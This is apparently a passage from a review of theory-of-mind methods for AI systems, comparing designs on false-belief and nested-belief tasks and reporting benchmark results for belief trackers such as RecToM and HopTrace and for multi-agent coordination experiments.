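| Design | Missed one event | Opposite goals | Unfamiliar rules | Nested three deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with overrides | Works with one correction | Works if the system also replaces its own goal | Fails, because it reasons with its own rules | Possible, but every level needs its own corrections |
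| Bayes' rule | Works, because the other's belief is a separate quantity | Works, but underrates an opponent who reasons as deeply | Works only if the rules are among its hypotheses | Works in small problems, at a steeply rising cost |
| NARS | Possible with a rule about who saw the event, but untested | Can express it, but untested | Can learn the agent's habits, slowly | Can express it, but untested |
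| Possible worlds | Works, and we can prove it | Partly, because it tracks beliefs but not goals | Fails, because it assumes perfect logic | Works by following three arrows |
| Factive mindreading | Partly: detects ignorance but can't predict the mistake | Can exploit ignorance but not error | Fails once knowledge no longer predicts action | Fails if any belief in the chain is false |
| Minimal theory of mind | Works for an object's location | Works for rivalry over objects, but not for bluffing | Fails if the agent breaks the four principles | Fails, because registrations don't nest |

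Opponents are harder than partners for a system that simulates others, because it starts by assigning them its own goals. If its goal is for Sally to find the marble, it will attribute that goal to Anne too until it detects a difference. Raileanu and colleagues' game-playing agents avoided this by treating the other player's goal as an unknown. A factive mindreader can hide the marble while Sally is out and represent that she won't know where it is. But it can't plan around her going to the basket, because it doesn't represent that she will go there.

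None of the designs copes well with unfamiliar reasoning. If a robot usually searches where it believes an object is *not*, an observer that assumes agents search where they believe the object is will get the robot's beliefs backwards. More watching won't correct the error unless the observer considers the possibility that the robot is contrary. An observer that gives this possibility a prior probability of just 1% can correct the error quickly, provided that on some trips it knows independently what the robot has seen. If a contrary robot goes to the "wrong" place 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, each of these trips that ends at the wrong place multiplies the odds that the robot is contrary by nine. After three, the probability is 88%.

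Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that the same problem arises even with ordinary people. In one false-belief story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Nearly everyone says he will look in the blue cupboard, but nothing in the story rules out that Maxi knows his mother likes to keep food in the green one. Apperly and colleagues conclude that evidence never settles what someone thinks, and that people succeed because they fill the gaps with assumptions they have learned to share. A machine with a different history may fill them differently, so on this view it would need practice with the people it deals with as well as better inference.

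### Questions that look deeper than they are

Researchers usually measure nesting by counting the beliefs in a question. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, show that this can mislead. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where it went. To measure how much nesting a question really requires, You and colleagues take the first agent in the chain, then the first two, and so on, and find the latest event that settles each belief:

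*r* = number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ

Here *k* is the number of agents in the chain, and *s*₂, for example, is the event that determines what Amy thinks Ben thinks. The cake question has *k* = 4 but *r* = 1. Of the four-level questions in Hi-ToM, only 2.5% have *r* = 4, and in 85% the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

A new test by You and colleagues, HopToM, therefore makes each level of belief depend on a different event. When they answered directly, four language models averaged 73.5% on questions with one level, 43.6% with three and 20.0% with four. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, scored 92.0%, 58.5% and 32.5%. People scored 6.7% on four levels, although they had to answer from memory. When models were wrong, they had often used the evidence for a shallower belief.

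### Adding a belief tracker

Several methods give a language model an explicit record of who believes what. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecToM, which rebuilds the story from each character's point of view. To find out what Amy thinks Ben thinks, it constructs Amy's version of events and then Ben's version from hers. HopTrace, by You and colleagues, has the model read the story once and list the events, noting who knew about each one and who knew that they knew. An ordinary program then looks up the answer. The list is a single shared store with labels, and the method uses 20 to 39 times fewer tokens than methods that call the model repeatedly.

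The table compares each method with step-by-step reasoning by the same model.

| Model | Test | Reasoning alone | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | BigToM, one level | 99.0% | 99.5% (RecToM) |
| GPT-5.4 | FanToM, one or two levels | 88.0% | 97.5% (RecToM) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hi-ToM, up to four levels | 77.8% | 100% (RecToM) |
| GPT-6 Sol | Hi-ToM, up to four levels | 80.3% | 82.4% (HopTrace) |
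| GPT-6 Sol | HopToM, up to five levels | 58.0% | 78.4% (HopTrace) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HopToM, up to five levels | 43.2% | 77.0% (HopTrace) |

HopTrace still helps 2026 models, but mainly on nested questions. On HopToM questions with one level, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly lower with HopTrace (89%) than without it (94%), presumably because it sometimes recorded an event wrongly. On questions with five levels, HopTrace raised its score from 44% to 90%.

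RecToM's perfect score may depend on details of the set-up. When You and colleagues ran it with the newer GPT-6 Sol, adapted prompts and a larger set of the questions, it scored 79.2% on Hi-ToM, slightly below reasoning alone. RecToM also relies on test-specific rules about who can observe what. With GPT-5.4, it used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for reasoning alone.

Lei and colleagues also tested which part of the method matters. When GPT-5.4 updated the record itself instead of having a program do it, its Hi-ToM score stayed at 100%. When they replaced the record of facts with a list of the events each character had observed, the score fell to 93%. The same change lowered the smaller Gemma-4's score from 99.5% to 88.3%. Both models scored higher when each character's current view of the world was written out.

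### From belief to action

A system can have a correct record of another agent's beliefs and still fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small downloadable models. On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, so it could often use the information when prompted.

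On DynToM, a test in which mental states change over several scenes, even a correct table of those states raised accuracy only a little, from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. A symbolic belief tracker from 2023 raised Llama's score on Hi-ToM from 41.4% to 47.5%. Saxena and colleagues did not test larger models, which may make better use of such help.

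In *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a robot helper watches a video of someone at home and has to work out, for example, that they are looking for something in the wrong place, then plan how to help. GPT-4o's action accuracy was 2.91% when it first wrote down its own and the person's beliefs, desires and intentions, compared with 0.82% when it skipped these steps and 0.90% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The structure helped, but GPT-4o still failed almost every time. A model trained on the benchmark's own examples and rewarded for consistent reasoning scored about 12 percentage points higher, so training seems to matter more than the format.

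Results from teamwork are mixed too. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) reports that pairs of agents trained with a structured record of beliefs consistently outperformed pairs trained by the same method without one, in Minecraft, web and software-tool tasks. The advantage was largest when agents had to keep track of things they couldn't see. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), which used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, an agent with a Bayesian model of its partner also beat the other language-model agents. That paper measures a "belief-action gap", the share of decisions in which an agent has the right belief about its partner but still duplicates the partner's work or follows an outdated plan.

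But explicit prediction can also hurt performance. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated person and a robot do 1,000 household tasks together, each controlled by its own copy of a language model. Requiring each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. With DeepSeek V3.2, the rate fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. The researchers suspect that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Seeing what the partner was doing worked better. It cut DeepSeek's unnecessary work from 38.2% to 28.1% and left its success rate slightly higher, at 83.6%. The agents predicted actions, not beliefs, so these results don't count directly against belief tracking, but they do show that using a poor model of a partner can be worse than using none.

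A system may not need explicit beliefs when the task is simple. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learns to infer beliefs as hidden variables, without examples labelled with the right belief. It often predicted actions as well as or better than methods that had such labels or feedback, but the tests involved a single step and only a few possible beliefs.

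### Leakage and isolation

Letting information pass freely between a system's own view and its view of others can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a partner is right 95% of the time. If the system would otherwise have to guess between two boxes, adopting the partner's belief raises its accuracy from 50% to 95%. If it has seen the object itself and is right 99% of the time, adopting the partner's belief lowers its accuracy to 95%. This is an altercentric error. An egocentric error occurs when the system's own belief affects its estimate of what the partner believes. A system that keeps the two views completely separate avoids both errors, but it can't learn from a partner what is in a box it has never opened.

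Szlatincsán and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. In some runs, the two agents automatically pooled what they knew about objects whenever they were in the same room, and each added its partner's knowledge to its own record without labeling its source. Pooling made tasks 25% shorter with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 23% shorter with DeepSeek, while success rates hardly changed. But the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded less often (54.3%, down from 60.9%) and did more unnecessary work. When its agents could also see what their partner was doing, success rose to 62.3%.

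The researchers think the weak model couldn't tell that its partner had caused the changes in its record. It might also have had too many objects to keep track of. Putting the partner's name on each pooled item would help separate these explanations, but they didn't test this.

By Hintikka's principle, a system can safely adopt what Anne knows but not what she merely believes. The system has to judge whether she knows something, and it may judge wrongly. It can correct this mistake later if it labels what it adopts from her. If Anne turns out to have been guessing, the system can find everything labeled "from Anne" and check it again. Without labels, it can't tell which of its beliefs came from her.
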